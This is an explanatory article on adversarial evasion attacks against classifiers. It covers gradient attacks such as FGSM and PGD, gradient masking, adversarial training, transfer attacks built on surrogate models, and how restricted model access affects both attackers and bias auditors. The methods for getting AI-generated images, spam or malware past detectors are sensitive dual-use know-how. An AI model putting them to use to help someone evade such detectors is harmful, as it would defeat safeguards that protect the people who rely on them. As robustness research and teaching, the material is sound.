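# Gradient and transfer evasion attacks on classifiers, and the effects of restricting model access

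## What can someone do with each level of access to a classifier?

An evasion attack changes an input so that a machine-learning classifier gives it the wrong label. For example, a spammer might reword a message until it gets through a filter, or someone might alter the pixels of an AI-generated picture so that a detector labels it a photograph. The difficulty depends a good deal on what the attacker knows about the classifier, especially whether they have its weights, the numbers set during training that determine its output for every input. Operators worried about evasion therefore have a reason to keep the weights private. But access also affects what researchers, journalists and regulators can establish when they test classifiers for bias, such as whether a face-analysis system makes more mistakes on one group of people than on another.

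### Scores, thresholds and errors

Most classifiers work in two steps. A function g takes the input x, such as the pixels of an image, and returns a number called the score. The classifier then labels the image "AI-generated" if the score is at or above a threshold, and "photograph" if it is below. Training shapes g, but the operator can change the threshold in a minute without retraining.

Suppose an operator tests a detector on 500 photographs and 500 AI-generated images. An attacker then alters all the generated images and submits them again.

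| Images | Labelled "AI-generated" | Labelled "photograph" |
|---|---|---|
| 500 photographs | 10 | 490 |
| 500 AI-generated images, unaltered | 450 | 50 |
| The same 500 generated images, after the attack | 90 | 410 |

A false positive is a photograph that the detector labels as generated. The detector mislabels 10 of 500 photographs, a false positive rate of 2%. A false negative is a generated image that it labels as a photograph. Before the attack, it mislabels 50 of 500 generated images, a false negative rate of 10%. Raising the threshold makes false positives rarer and false negatives more common, so either rate means little without the other.

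AUROC avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the classifier scores a random positive case (here a generated image) above a random negative one (a photograph), so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The name stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. The table gives only labels, not scores, so we can't calculate the exact AUROC from it, but we can find limits. The 500 unaltered generated images and 500 unaltered photographs make 500 × 500 = 250,000 pairs. In 450 × 490 = 220,500 of them, the generated image is above the threshold and the photograph is below it, so the ranking is right. In 50 × 10 = 500 pairs, the reverse is true, so the ranking is wrong. The other 29,000 pairs could be ranked either way, so the AUROC could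 be anywhere from 0.882 to 0.998.

The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that the classifier mislabels, here 410 of 500, or 82%. The detector had already missed 50 of those images before the attack. Excluding them, the attack succeeded on 360 of 450, or 80%. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) note in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that many papers require the classifier to have labeled the original input correctly, and some do not. The choice hardly matters with a good classifier, but if a detector misses half of all generated images, an attacker who changed nothing could claim a 50% success rate without that requirement.

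### Evasion and its budget

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a standard vocabulary for this field, most recently in March 2025. That edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), first separates attacks by when they happen. In evasion, which happens after training, the attacker changes an input but not the classifier. In poisoning, which happens during training, the attacker corrupts the training data, or in some variants the model itself, so that the classifier learns something false and may later mislabel inputs the attacker never touched. Cleaning the training data helps against poisoning but not against evasion.

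An evader who could change anything would have an easy life. They could swap the generated picture for a real photograph, and the detector would be right to pass it. Researchers therefore fix a perturbation budget, the largest change that the attack may make, and write it ε. For images the usual measure is the maximum-change norm, which looks only at the pixel value that moved furthest:

‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

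where x is the original image and x′ the altered one. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and papers usually rescale them to run from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 thus lets each value move up or down by eight steps, about 3% of the range from black to white, and 16/255 allows twice that. The limit on any single pixel is tight, but the attacker may move all of them at once, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values to move. Other norms permit other kinds of change. As Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, describe, a limit on the sum of all the changes leads to attacks that alter a few pixels heavily, like salt-and-pepper noise.

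None of this carries over neatly to text, because an attacker can only replace a word or leave it alone, not change it by 3%. The new sentence also has to keep the old meaning, so a budget for text typically combines a count of altered words with some test of meaning. In software files, the program's function has to survive. Carlini and colleagues point out that the size of the change may not matter there at all, because a malicious program that has doubled in length is still a successful evasion if it runs as before and the detector passes it. The file format can also restrict which changes are practical. In a PDF, it is easy to add objects but hard to remove them without breaking the file, so a realistic budget allows only additions.

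Attackers outside a laboratory mostly have no reason to keep their changes within a norm budget ε. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial ones. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred their images rather than computing perturbations. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm budgets match real threats poorly, but defend them because a classifier that fails under such a narrow limit will almost certainly fail under a looser one. That seems right, but a classifier that withstands perturbations of up to 8/255 may still misclassify a cropped image.

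The study of evasion began with spam filters. Vassilev and colleagues trace attacks on linear filters to 2004 and a theoretical forerunner to 1988. Today's methods build on two papers from 2013. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013, treated evasion as a minimisation problem. The attacker lowers the classifier's score as far as possible within a limit on how much the input can change, because an input that barely crosses the threshold can be caught again if the operator moves the threshold slightly. In their tests on detectors of malicious PDF files, with the false positive rate held at 0.5%, adding five to ten keywords got almost every malicious file past a linear classifier. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, studied deep networks that classify images.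 They searched for the smallest change to an image that would flip its label, called the resulting images "adversarial examples", and found that those built against one network often fooled others.

### From the weights down to nothing

NIST sorts attackers by knowledge into white-box (full knowledge), black-box (little or none, perhaps with the ability to submit queries) and gray-box (anything between). These standard categories are coarse. "Black-box" covers both someone who can read thousands of exact scores and someone who has never received an answer from the system. Comparing attackers with auditors is easier when access is removed one piece at a time.

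Someone who has a classifier's weights and the code to run them can score any number of altered images on a private copy without the operator noticing. They can also compute the input gradient, which is the rate at which the score changes with each part of the input, and use it to determine which way to change each pixel. NIST's definition of white-box also includes access to the training data, but computing gradients does not require it. Complete knowledge of the model and its parameters, which is the narrower definition in Carlini and colleagues, is enough for a white-box attack.

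An auditor with the same copy can measure error rates on any collection of images, use gradients to see which parts of a face the score depends on, and search deliberately for the worst failures. This search is the same computation as the attacker's attack. Carlini and colleagues describe a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding the fault, but a directed search may find it directly.

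An auditor who has the weights may still lack the threshold, which may be stored in the operator's settings instead of the model file. Without the threshold, the auditor can compute an AUROC for each group of people but not the false positive rate that each group actually faces. The auditor also can't learn from the weights what the developers intended. Cen and Alur (2024) raise the issue of intent in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, a study of how much access an audit requires, because much of US law takes intent into account.

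Now suppose that the operator keeps the file and offers an interface that returns scores. The exact gradient is gone, but an attacker can estimate it by submitting slightly different versions of an image and comparing the answers. NIST calls these score-based attacks. They cost queries, which the operator can count, limit or charge for. An auditor loses surprisingly little at this step. Scores on a well-labelled set of test images yield the AUROC for each group and both error rates at any threshold one cares to try. (Cen and Alur class access to a model's output probabilities as gray-box, while NIST files score queries under black-box, so the word alone does not settle what a given auditor was able to see.)

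If the interface returns only labels, a two-class detector answers each query with a yes or no. Attackers can still use what NIST calls decision-based attacks, which search along the boundary between the two labels for the point nearest to the original input. An auditor can still measure the error rates at the current threshold, which are the ones that affect people, but can't calculate the AUROC. If a group has many false positives, it is also hard to tell from labels alone whether their scores are just above the threshold, where a small adjustment would help, or far above it.

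Cen and Alur consider this level of access, choosing inputs and seeing outputs, the minimum for a meaningful audit. They compare it to crash-testing a car without inspecting every component. Their main reason is that the evidence comes from the actual system in use. They add that auditors can run one standard test on many systems, before release if necessary. They also say the results are guaranteed to reflect how the system behaves in practice, but this is true only if the operator runs the same model for the auditor as for everyone else.

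Without queries, attackers and auditors differ in what they can do. An attacker who can submit nothing in advance, but knows how the operator built the classifier or has some of its training data or similar data, can train a substitute model, called a surrogate. The attacker can then compute the attack on the surrogate and submit the result to the target, the classifier under attack. Biggio and colleagues simulated something close to this. Their attacker knew the features and the type of classifier and had 100 files, a fifth of the number used to train the target. This attacker evaded the target only slightly less often than one with full knowledge. In the main experiment, the target had labelled those 100 files, which amounts to query access, but using the true labels gave similar results. The classifiers were small and used keyword counts, so the finding shows that the approach can work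 but shows little about how well it works on a modern image detector.

An auditor with the same knowledge can only suspect problems in the model. If a training set has few dark-skinned faces, the auditor has reason to expect errors on them. A description of the training procedure can reveal a bad choice of objective. Cen and Alur cite Facebook's news feed, which around 2017 gave emoji reactions five times the weight of "likes" and so amplified emotional content. But the same data and procedure can produce many models that may differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness, so an auditor who has seen everything except the trained model still cannot state its error rate for any group.

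With the least access, an outsider knows only what the classifier is for. Demontis and colleagues regard this as the most realistic setting for an attacker. The attacker cannot query the classifier, has not seen its training data and does not know its type, only that it reads pixels. They gather images of the right kind, train a surrogate on them, and hope that an attack on the surrogate also works on the classifier. An auditor with this little access can compute nothing about the classifier without records of its past decisions. New York City's Local Law 144, which requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools, relies on such records. Under the city's rules, auditors must use historical data where there is enough of it and may not use inferred data on race or sex, so applicants who did not state theirs are left out of that part of the analysis. The records also cover only cases that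 have arisen, and Cen and Alur observe that an auditor needs queries to test any others.

Security researchers distrust defenses that depend on hiding how a system works. Carlini and colleagues accept that a defender may keep a small secret, provided that it is easy to replace after a leak and nobody can extract it through queries. Model weights fit these conditions poorly, since replacing them means retraining and every answer to a query reveals some information about them. Keeping them secret can still be worthwhile if it makes attacks fail more often, but it removes access that both attackers and auditors use. An attacker without the weights can use a surrogate model instead, and may need only one altered image to get through. An auditor cannot do the same, because the surrogate's bias is not the target's.

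## How does an attack use a classifier's own gradients?

Developers train a neural network by lowering its loss, a number that grows as the network gives the correct label a lower probability. At each step, the training software calculates how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, then moves all the weights in the direction that lowers it. An attacker who has the weights can keep them fixed, calculate how the loss changes with each pixel of an input image instead, and move the pixels in the direction that raises it. With a detector of AI-generated images, raising the loss on a generated image lowers the image's score.

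Written out, the attacker looks for the change δ that solves

maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where x is the original image, y its correct label, L the loss and ε the perturbation budget. The new pixel values also have to stay between 0 and 1. The attacker works with the loss rather than the label because the label stays the same until the image crosses the threshold and then flips, so it gives no clue about which way to go. The loss changes a little with almost every pixel.

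Attacks usually can't solve this problem exactly for a large network. Carlini and colleagues point out that a few hundred random samples are often enough to estimate an average error, but finding the worst case within a budget is normally computationally infeasible. Practical attacks approximate the worst case, so a measured success rate is only a lower bound on what a better attack could achieve.

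### One step, and 10,000 pixels

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a very cheap approximation. Close to the original image, they assumed, the loss is nearly a straight-line function of the pixels:

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

Here gᵢ is the input gradient at pixel i. The budget limits each δᵢ separately, so the attacker can settle each term on its own. A term is largest when δᵢ equals +ε where gᵢ is positive and −ε where gᵢ is negative. The result is the fast gradient sign method:

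x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

where ∇ₓL is the list of all the gᵢ. The attacker computes one gradient and is done. The size of each gᵢ drops out of the formula, so a pixel that hardly matters moves as far as one that matters a lot.

To see why this works, take a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. It reads 10,000 pixels, each weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and a generated image scores 1 above the threshold. The attacker lowers every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.01 and raises every pixel that has a negative weight by 0.01. On a scale from 0 to 1 that is two or three of the 255 steps between black and white. Each pixel lowers the score by only 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, but all of them push the same way:

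10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1.0

The image is now at the threshold, and the slightest further change takes it below.

Suppose instead that the attacker tosses a coin for each pixel to decide whether to raise or lower it by 0.01. About half the changes raise the score and about half lower it, so they nearly cancel. The net change typically grows with the square root of the number of pixels, so the score moves by about √10,000 × 0.0001 = 0.01. To move the score as far as the gradient attack does, the random changes would need to be about 100 times larger, which is the entire range from black to white.

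The ratio between the two results is the square root of the number of pixel values, which is 100 here and about 390 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. An input with more dimensions therefore lets an attacker add up more small changes, while the limit on each change stays the same. For the same reason, a classifier can be very stable under random noise and still fail under a change of the same size in the right direction, so testing it with noise is a poor way to judge its resistance to attacks.

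Goodfellow and colleagues tested the idea on a linear model that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s, where the method is exact. A budget of 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. That budget is large, but the images are almost pure black and white, and people can still read them after the attack. A deeper network trained on all ten digits mislabelled 89.4% of the altered images. The researchers also trained networks on randomly altered digits, but the error rate under attack remained 86% to 90%, which fits the coin-toss calculation.

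The straight-line assumption is less certain for deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested it by tracing exactly where a network's output bends as the input moves. The assumption requires the original image and its altered version to lie on the same straight stretch, but they didn't, and the output bent more often along the attack's direction than along random ones. The paper concludes that this falsifies the basic assumption of the linear explanation. That conclusion may be too strong, because a function can have many small bends and still climb steadily, which is all the attack needs. But the finding is a reason to distrust a single long step.

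### Many small steps

A single step also gains little from a larger budget. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that the fast gradient sign method produced error rates of about 63% to 69% on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, for budgets from 2/255 to 32/255. The sixteenfold increase made little difference, presumably because the direction computed at the original image is no longer right further away.

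The obvious remedy is to take a short step, compute the gradient again and repeat. This is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard test:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

The step size α is smaller than the budget, and Π is the projection, which returns any image that has left the budget to the nearest one inside it. With a maximum-change budget, this just means clipping each pixel separately. Take a pixel that starts at 100 on the scale from 0 to 255, with a budget of 8 and steps of 2. After four steps upward it has reached 108. A fifth would take it to 110, so the projection puts it back to 108. If the gradient later changes sign there, the pixel can turn round and come down again, which a single step doesn't allow. (The name says descent although the attacker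 is climbing, because descending on the negative of the loss is the same thing.)

An attacker taking repeated steps could get stuck at a local maximum of the loss and miss a much higher one nearby. Mądry and colleagues tested for this by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images. The runs ended at many altered images that were far apart, but their final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. Their experiment can't rule out a rare, isolated maximum, but it suggests that other gradient attacks would also have trouble finding one. A network they had hardened still labelled 56.1% of images correctly under a one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps and 45.8% under twenty.

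Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner's 2016 attack searches for the smallest change to an input that produces a wrong label. It minimises the size of the change together with a penalty for not yet fooling the classifier, so the natural result to report is the size of the change rather than a success rate.

### When the gradient misleads

A white-box attacker, who has the classifier's weights, should always be able to mount the strongest attack, because they can do everything a weaker attacker can, including ignoring the gradients and trying random changes on a private copy. So when a weaker attack does better than a gradient attack, this points to a problem with the test, most likely that the gradients were masked. Masked gradients are missing or useless for finding a successful change, even though such changes exist.

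If a defender rounds every pixel to one of a few grey levels before the image enters the network, a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same. The computed gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, and PGD has no direction to follow. A slightly larger change still moves the pixel to the next level and alters the score, so the network's weaknesses remain even though PGD can't use this gradient to find them.

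In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses that were said to withstand white-box attacks, all from papers accepted at a leading machine-learning conference that year. They found that seven depended on unusable gradients. Some broke the gradient outright, as rounding does. Others randomly changed the input or the network on every run, so a gradient computed for one run was wrong for the next. The rest passed the input through a long repeated computation, in which gradients shrink to nothing or grow without limit.

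For the first group, Athalye and colleagues ran the defended classifier as normal but replaced the part that disrupts the gradient with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If that part only cleans up an image and returns nearly the same image, the gradient computation can simply skip it. The gradient is then slightly wrong, but still good enough for an attack that takes many steps. Against randomness, they averaged the gradient over many runs. For the long computations, they rewrote the problem in terms of other variables whose gradients behave normally.

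Six of the seven defenses ended with accuracies between 0% and 9% under the budgets set in the original papers. The seventh, tested on handwritten digits, kept 55%. Three of the six papers had proposed combining their method with adversarial training, but these figures are for the method alone. Each team had tested its own defense and believed that it worked.

Carlini and colleagues (2019) turned this experience into checks that anyone can run on a claimed defense:

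- Many steps should do better than one.
- A larger budget should never lower the attack success rate, and with no budget at all the rate should reach 100%.
- Attacks that use no gradients should rarely succeed on an image where the gradient attack failed. This comparison has to go image by image, because an average can hide the exceptions.
- Doubling the number of steps should no longer help.

Some claims of robustness are mathematically impossible. Mądry and colleagues cite a 2015 result by Shaham, Yamada and Negahban, who reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7 after testing only with the fast gradient sign method. But a budget of 0.5 per pixel is enough to turn every image the same flat grey, and no classifier can label that correctly 70% of the time. The reported accuracy was high only because the attack was weak. Carlini and colleagues warn that a useless defense could pass every check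 on the list, so passing the checks is weaker evidence than failing them.

### Words and software files

An attacker can't change a word by a small amount, but gradients are still useful for text, because a neural network first converts each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers, and the loss has a gradient with respect to those numbers. If e is the list for the present word and e′ the list for a possible replacement, the straight-line approximation predicts that the swap will change the loss by

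(e′ − e) · ∇ₑL

One gradient computation therefore gives a rough ranking of every possible replacement at every position. The attacker then has to run the classifier on the promising ones to see which work, because the approximation is reliable only for small changes and a swap is a large one. PGD can recompute the gradient after each short step, but a swap can't be divided into short steps.

For software files, Demontis and colleagues use the same procedure but replace the norm budget with a set of permitted modifications, for example those that leave a program working as before. After each step, the projection brings the modification back into that set. Suppose the inputs to the 10,000-pixel classifier are now yes-or-no features, such as whether a program calls a particular function, with the same weights of ±0.01. The attacker can no longer change a feature by 0.01, only switch it completely.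 Each switch moves the score by 0.01, so the attacker needs 100 of them to cover the distance of 1. If the file format allows only additions, they need 100 features that the file lacks, that have weights of the right sign, and that they can add without breaking anything.

Real weights are uneven, which helps the attacker. The size of each gradient did not matter with pixels, but an attacker who can switch only a limited number of features uses it to choose which ones. Switching a few heavily weighted features may be enough to evade the classifier. This is probably why adding a few keywords worked against the linear PDF detector that Biggio and colleagues tested.

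The constraints weaken the attack because the highest loss an attacker can reach within a smaller set of changes is never higher than within a larger one, and is often much lower. The attacker also has to produce a file or a sentence, but the gradient applies to its features, and Carlini and colleagues note that it can be hard to work back from the features to the file or sentence. Some classifiers for such data, including decision trees, have no useful gradient, but Demontis and colleagues mention that attackers can compute one on a smooth substitute model instead. These obstacles don't make text filters or malware detectors safe, because changes to their inputs need not be small.

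### Training on attacked inputs

The main defense to survive this kind of testing is adversarial training, in which developers attack their own classifier during training and teach it the correct labels for the altered images. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with the fast gradient sign method, weighting original and altered digits equally, and the error rate on altered digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

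That result looked better than it was. Mądry and colleagues found that, with large budgets, networks trained against the one-step attack learned to recognise the narrow set of images it produces and had no resistance to PGD. They therefore put PGD inside the training loop:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where θ stands for the weights. The inner problem is the attack from the start of this section, and the outer one is ordinary training on whatever the attack produces. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they used seven attack steps, so each training step needed seven extra gradient computations. The network also has to be large. Small ones trained this way gave up and assigned every image to the same class.

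Their network labelled 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly and 45.8% under PGD with a budget of 8/255. A similar network with normal training labelled 95.2% of the unaltered images correctly. The 45.8% figure has held up unusually well in later tests. Athalye and colleagues attacked the defense the following year, measured 47% accuracy, and found no sign of masked gradients. In late 2020, *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, the paper on the public leaderboard RobustBench, reported 44.04% for a version of the model under a stronger test. Four other defenses on the same list scored below 2%, and an ordinary network with 94.78% accuracy on unaltered images scored 0.00%.

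The stronger test is AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes it as the leaderboard's standard tool. AutoAttack combines four attacks, and a model gets credit for an image only if it withstands all of them. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), two are versions of PGD with different loss functions, and the others are FAB and Square Attack. FAB looks for the smallest successful change. Square Attack uses no gradients, so it provides some protection against gradient masking. When Croce and Hein retested more than 50 defended models, they often found accuracies more than ten percentage points below the published ones.

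Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, collected the results for all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench. These are the best on three of its test sets, where CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but with a hundred classes:

| Test set and budget | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Attack success rate | Best undefended model, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 20% | 99.50% |
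| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 40% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 21% | 91.00% |

The attack success rate is calculated from the two columns before it and counts only images that the model labelled correctly before the attack. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack has improved substantially since the Mądry model, from about 44% to 75%. But the budget is still so small that most people would see no important difference in the images, and the ImageNet figure is for half that budget.

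The defense also lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. The last column somewhat overstates the loss, because the best undefended models often have different designs. Where Bunzel could compare models of identical design, the average loss was 4 to 14 percentage points, depending on the test. That loss may outweigh the benefit for an operator whose classifier rarely faces attackers.

These numbers may understate what later defenses can do, since the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024. They may also overstate robustness, because AutoAttack is a fixed set of attacks and developers could tune a defense to it without meaning to. For this reason, *RobustBench*, the 2021 paper by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues on the leaderboard, invites outsiders to submit attacks tailored to particular models. Even adversarial training can mask gradients; *Auto-ART* reports that TRADES, a well-known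 variant, does so under some settings. Athalye and colleagues note that training against one kind of budget gives only limited protection against others.

The benchmark also assumes the attacker must succeed on each image they are given. But someone who wants to pass off a generated picture as a photograph can alter several, test them on a private copy of the detector, and submit only one that gets through. An attack that works on one picture in five may therefore be enough.

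## Why does an attack built on one classifier fool another?

An attacker who lacks the target's weights can compute an attack on a surrogate classifier instead. The surrogate has different weights and often a different design, so the attack may not work on the target. When it does, the main reason is that the two classifiers' input gradients point in partly the same direction.

### The angle between two gradients

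Demontis and colleagues derive the effect of a transfer attack from the same straight-line approximation that underlies the fast gradient sign method. The algebra is simplest with a budget on the Euclidean length of the change, written ‖δ‖, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Let ĝ be the input gradient of the surrogate's loss at the original image, and g the gradient of the target's loss there. The surrogate's loss rises fastest along ĝ, so the attacker spends the whole budget in that direction:

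δ = ε · ĝ / ‖ĝ‖

The attacker submits the altered image to the target, whose loss rises by about

δ · g = ε · (ĝ · g) / ‖ĝ‖

This is ε times the projection of the target's gradient on the surrogate's normalised gradient, or in other words the part of g that lies along ĝ. With the target's weights, the attacker would have used g instead of ĝ, and the loss would have risen by

ε · (g · g) / ‖g‖ = ε · ‖g‖

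Dividing the first rise by the second gives

R = (ĝ · g) / (‖ĝ‖ ‖g‖) = cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. If they point the same way, R is 1 and the attacker loses nothing by not having the weights. At 60 degrees R is 0.5, so the transfer attack raises the loss half as much as a white-box attack. At 90 degrees it has no effect, and beyond that it makes the target more confident of the correct label.

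With the maximum-change budget that most image experiments use, the attacker moves every pixel by ε according to the sign of ĝ. A pixel then helps the attack if the two gradients have the same sign there and hurts it if they don't. Take again the linear classifier with 10,000 pixels and weights of ±0.01, where a white-box attacker had to change each pixel by 0.01 to bring the image to the threshold. Suppose that the surrogate's weights have the right sign on 75% of the pixels. Then 7,500 changes lower the target's score and 2,500 raise it, so a change of 0.01 per pixel lowers the score by

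(7,500 − 2,500) × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.5

The attacker needed 1, so they must double the change.

| Pixels where the signs match | Net number of pixels that lower the score | Effect relative to a white-box attack | Change needed per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10,000 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 75% | 5,000 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| 60% | 2,000 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| 51% | 200 | 0.02 | 0.5 |

When the surrogate matches the target on 60% of the pixels, the attack needs five times the white-box change, which is only about 13 of the 255 steps between black and white. A budget of 8/255 is enough if they match on about 66% or more. So a surrogate can be a rather poor copy of the target and still be useful, but it does have to resemble the target. Two classifiers with unrelated weights would match on about half the pixels, and an attack built on one would affect the other no more than random noise.

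### What makes a good surrogate

Demontis and colleagues measured three quantities that affect transfer. The first is the size of the target's gradient, ‖g‖, which limits what any attack can achieve, even a white-box one, and which the attacker cannot change. The second is gradient alignment, the cosine R. The third is the variability of the surrogate's loss, meaning how much the loss at a given point changes when the surrogate is retrained on a fresh sample of similar data. If it changes a lot, a high point the attacker found may be an accident of one training run, and the target's loss is probably not high there.

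Demontis and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish handwritten 8s from 9s, using 5,900 images for each target and 5,900 different ones for each surrogate, and made no queries to the targets. For each type of classifier they trained a complex version, which could fit its training data closely, and a simpler one, usually by penalising large weights. Among the types they could attack directly, the complex targets had larger gradients and were easier to fool than the simpler ones. But attacks computed on the simpler surrogates transferred better on average, even when the attacker had only a fifth of the images. The researchers found much the same with Android malware, where the attack could change a program only by adding up to 30 features.

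Transfer attacks also came closer to the white-box error rate when the surrogate's and target's gradients were better aligned. The attacker can't use this directly, because calculating the cosine between the gradients requires the target's gradient. They can instead choose a simple surrogate, but this makes the changes to the input larger and more visible.

Some of the targets were random forests, which have no gradient and classify an input by passing it through many decision trees. On the digits, attacks built on most of the other classifiers still fooled them. One tree tested whether a pixel was above 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028, which was enough to send the image down the wrong branch. The forests were much harder to fool on the malware data, where an attack changes only a few features.

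The neural networks in these experiments were tiny by today's standards, with two hidden layers of 50 neurons each for the digits. For larger image networks, *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that adversarially trained networks make better surrogates than ordinary ones. Ordinary networks tend to depend on small, localised parts of an image, so changes computed on one are more specific to that network. Attacks can still transfer well between ordinarily trained networks that are closely related, such as a smaller and a larger network from the same family.

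### Why separately trained classifiers resemble each other

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attribute the resemblance measured by the cosine to the training data. Photographs contain what they call non-robust features, patterns that help predict the label but that a tiny change to the pixels can reverse. People don't notice these patterns, but a network learns them along with ears and tails because using them lowers the training loss. Two networks trained on similar photographs will probably learn many of the same non-robust features, so an attack that reverses them on one network will also reverse them on the other.

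In the main experiment of "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features", researchers slightly altered a picture of, say, a dog until an ordinary network labelled it a cat, then put it in a new training set under "cat". They did the same with every class, giving each one its own fixed wrong label, so the entire training set looked mislabelled to a person. A new network trained on this set was then tested on unaltered pictures with correct labels. It got 43.7% right on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, and 64.4% on a simplified version of ImageNet. The visible content of the training pictures could only have taught the network that dogs are cats, which would have lowered its score, so what it learned about real cats must have come from the alterations.

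To connect this with transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on such a set. Attacks computed on the original network more often fooled the designs that had learned more from the alterations.

The results are less clear-cut for a second version of the experiment, in which the wrong labels were chosen at random. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) showed that faint traces of ordinary, visible features could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88% accuracy. This objection is weaker against the version with fixed wrong labels, because its visible features point to the wrong answer.

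Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed altered images that fool a network without using any real pattern in the data. The images did not transfer to other networks, and Ilyas and colleagues report that a new network trained on them could not learn to classify well. An attack can therefore fool one network without using shared features, but it seems to need them to transfer. Ilyas and colleagues accept that non-robust features are not the only source of vulnerability.

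An attacker can even build an attack from the data alone, without a surrogate. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) calculated the difference between the average handwritten 3 and the average 7, then shifted each digit a limited distance towards the other class. People could still read the digits easily. The accuracy of a linear classifier fell from 98.2% to 39%, that of a fully connected network from 99.3% to 43%, and that of a convolutional network, which applies small filters across the whole image, from 99.9% to 76%. Two accurate classifiers must both respond to much of what separates the classes, and on this task some of that difference lies along a single direction that anyone with the data can compute.

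### Overlapping directions, and a case without transfer

Tramèr and colleagues also counted the mutually perpendicular directions in which a change can fool a classifier. Under a linear approximation, the maximum number is the square of the ratio between the budget and the smallest successful change, up to the number of input dimensions. For example, suppose the smallest successful change along the gradient has length 1 and the budget is 5. A change of length 5 then succeeds if the cosine of its angle with the gradient is at least 1/5, and up to 5² = 25 mutually perpendicular directions meet this condition. A larger budget therefore allows a larger region of successful changes, which makes the regions of two classifiers more likely to overlap.

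On handwritten digits, an average of 44 perpendicular directions fooled one fully connected network, and about 25 of them also fooled a second. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%. Two convolutional networks shared far fewer directions. Of the 15 that fooled the first, only 2 also fooled the second, although random mixtures still fooled the second 63% of the time.

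The two networks' boundaries between labels were also close together. Along the attack's direction, the first network's label changed at an average distance of 1.64, and the second network's boundary was 0.32 from the first's. The attack's budget was 5. An attack that goes well past the surrogate's boundary will therefore usually cross the target's too, which is why Demontis and colleagues prefer attacks that use the full budget to attacks that stop at the smallest change that fools the surrogate.

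Tramèr and colleagues then showed by counterexample that two accurate classifiers can both be vulnerable without attacks transferring between them. They trained a linear and a quadratic classifier to separate 3s from 7s, and more than 60% of attacks transferred between the two. They then added an artificial mark to every image and retrained both classifiers. The mark gave two centre pixels opposite signs in a 3 and the same sign in a 7. A linear classifier can't use this rule, because neither pixel is informative on its own, but a quadratic classifier can multiply the two pixels together and classify the images perfectly. A standard gradient attack still fooled the linear classifier, and a change to the centre pixels fooled the quadratic one, but neither attack worked on the other classifier. The attacker had to combine the two changes to fool both.

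The example shows that a classifier can be vulnerable to white-box attacks without being vulnerable to transfer attacks. Real photographs don't have such a mark, so we can't use the example to estimate how often transfer fails in practice.

### How far the direction holds

Later theory adds the smoothness of the loss. *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, for example, a paper from 2025 on defending against both transfer and query attacks, treats smoothness and gradient similarity as separate properties of a model and a pair of models. If the target's gradient changes by at most β for each unit of distance that the image moves, the real rise in its loss lies within βε²/2 of the straight-line estimate:

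ε ‖g‖ cos θ − βε²/2 ≤ rise ≤ ε ‖g‖ cos θ + βε²/2

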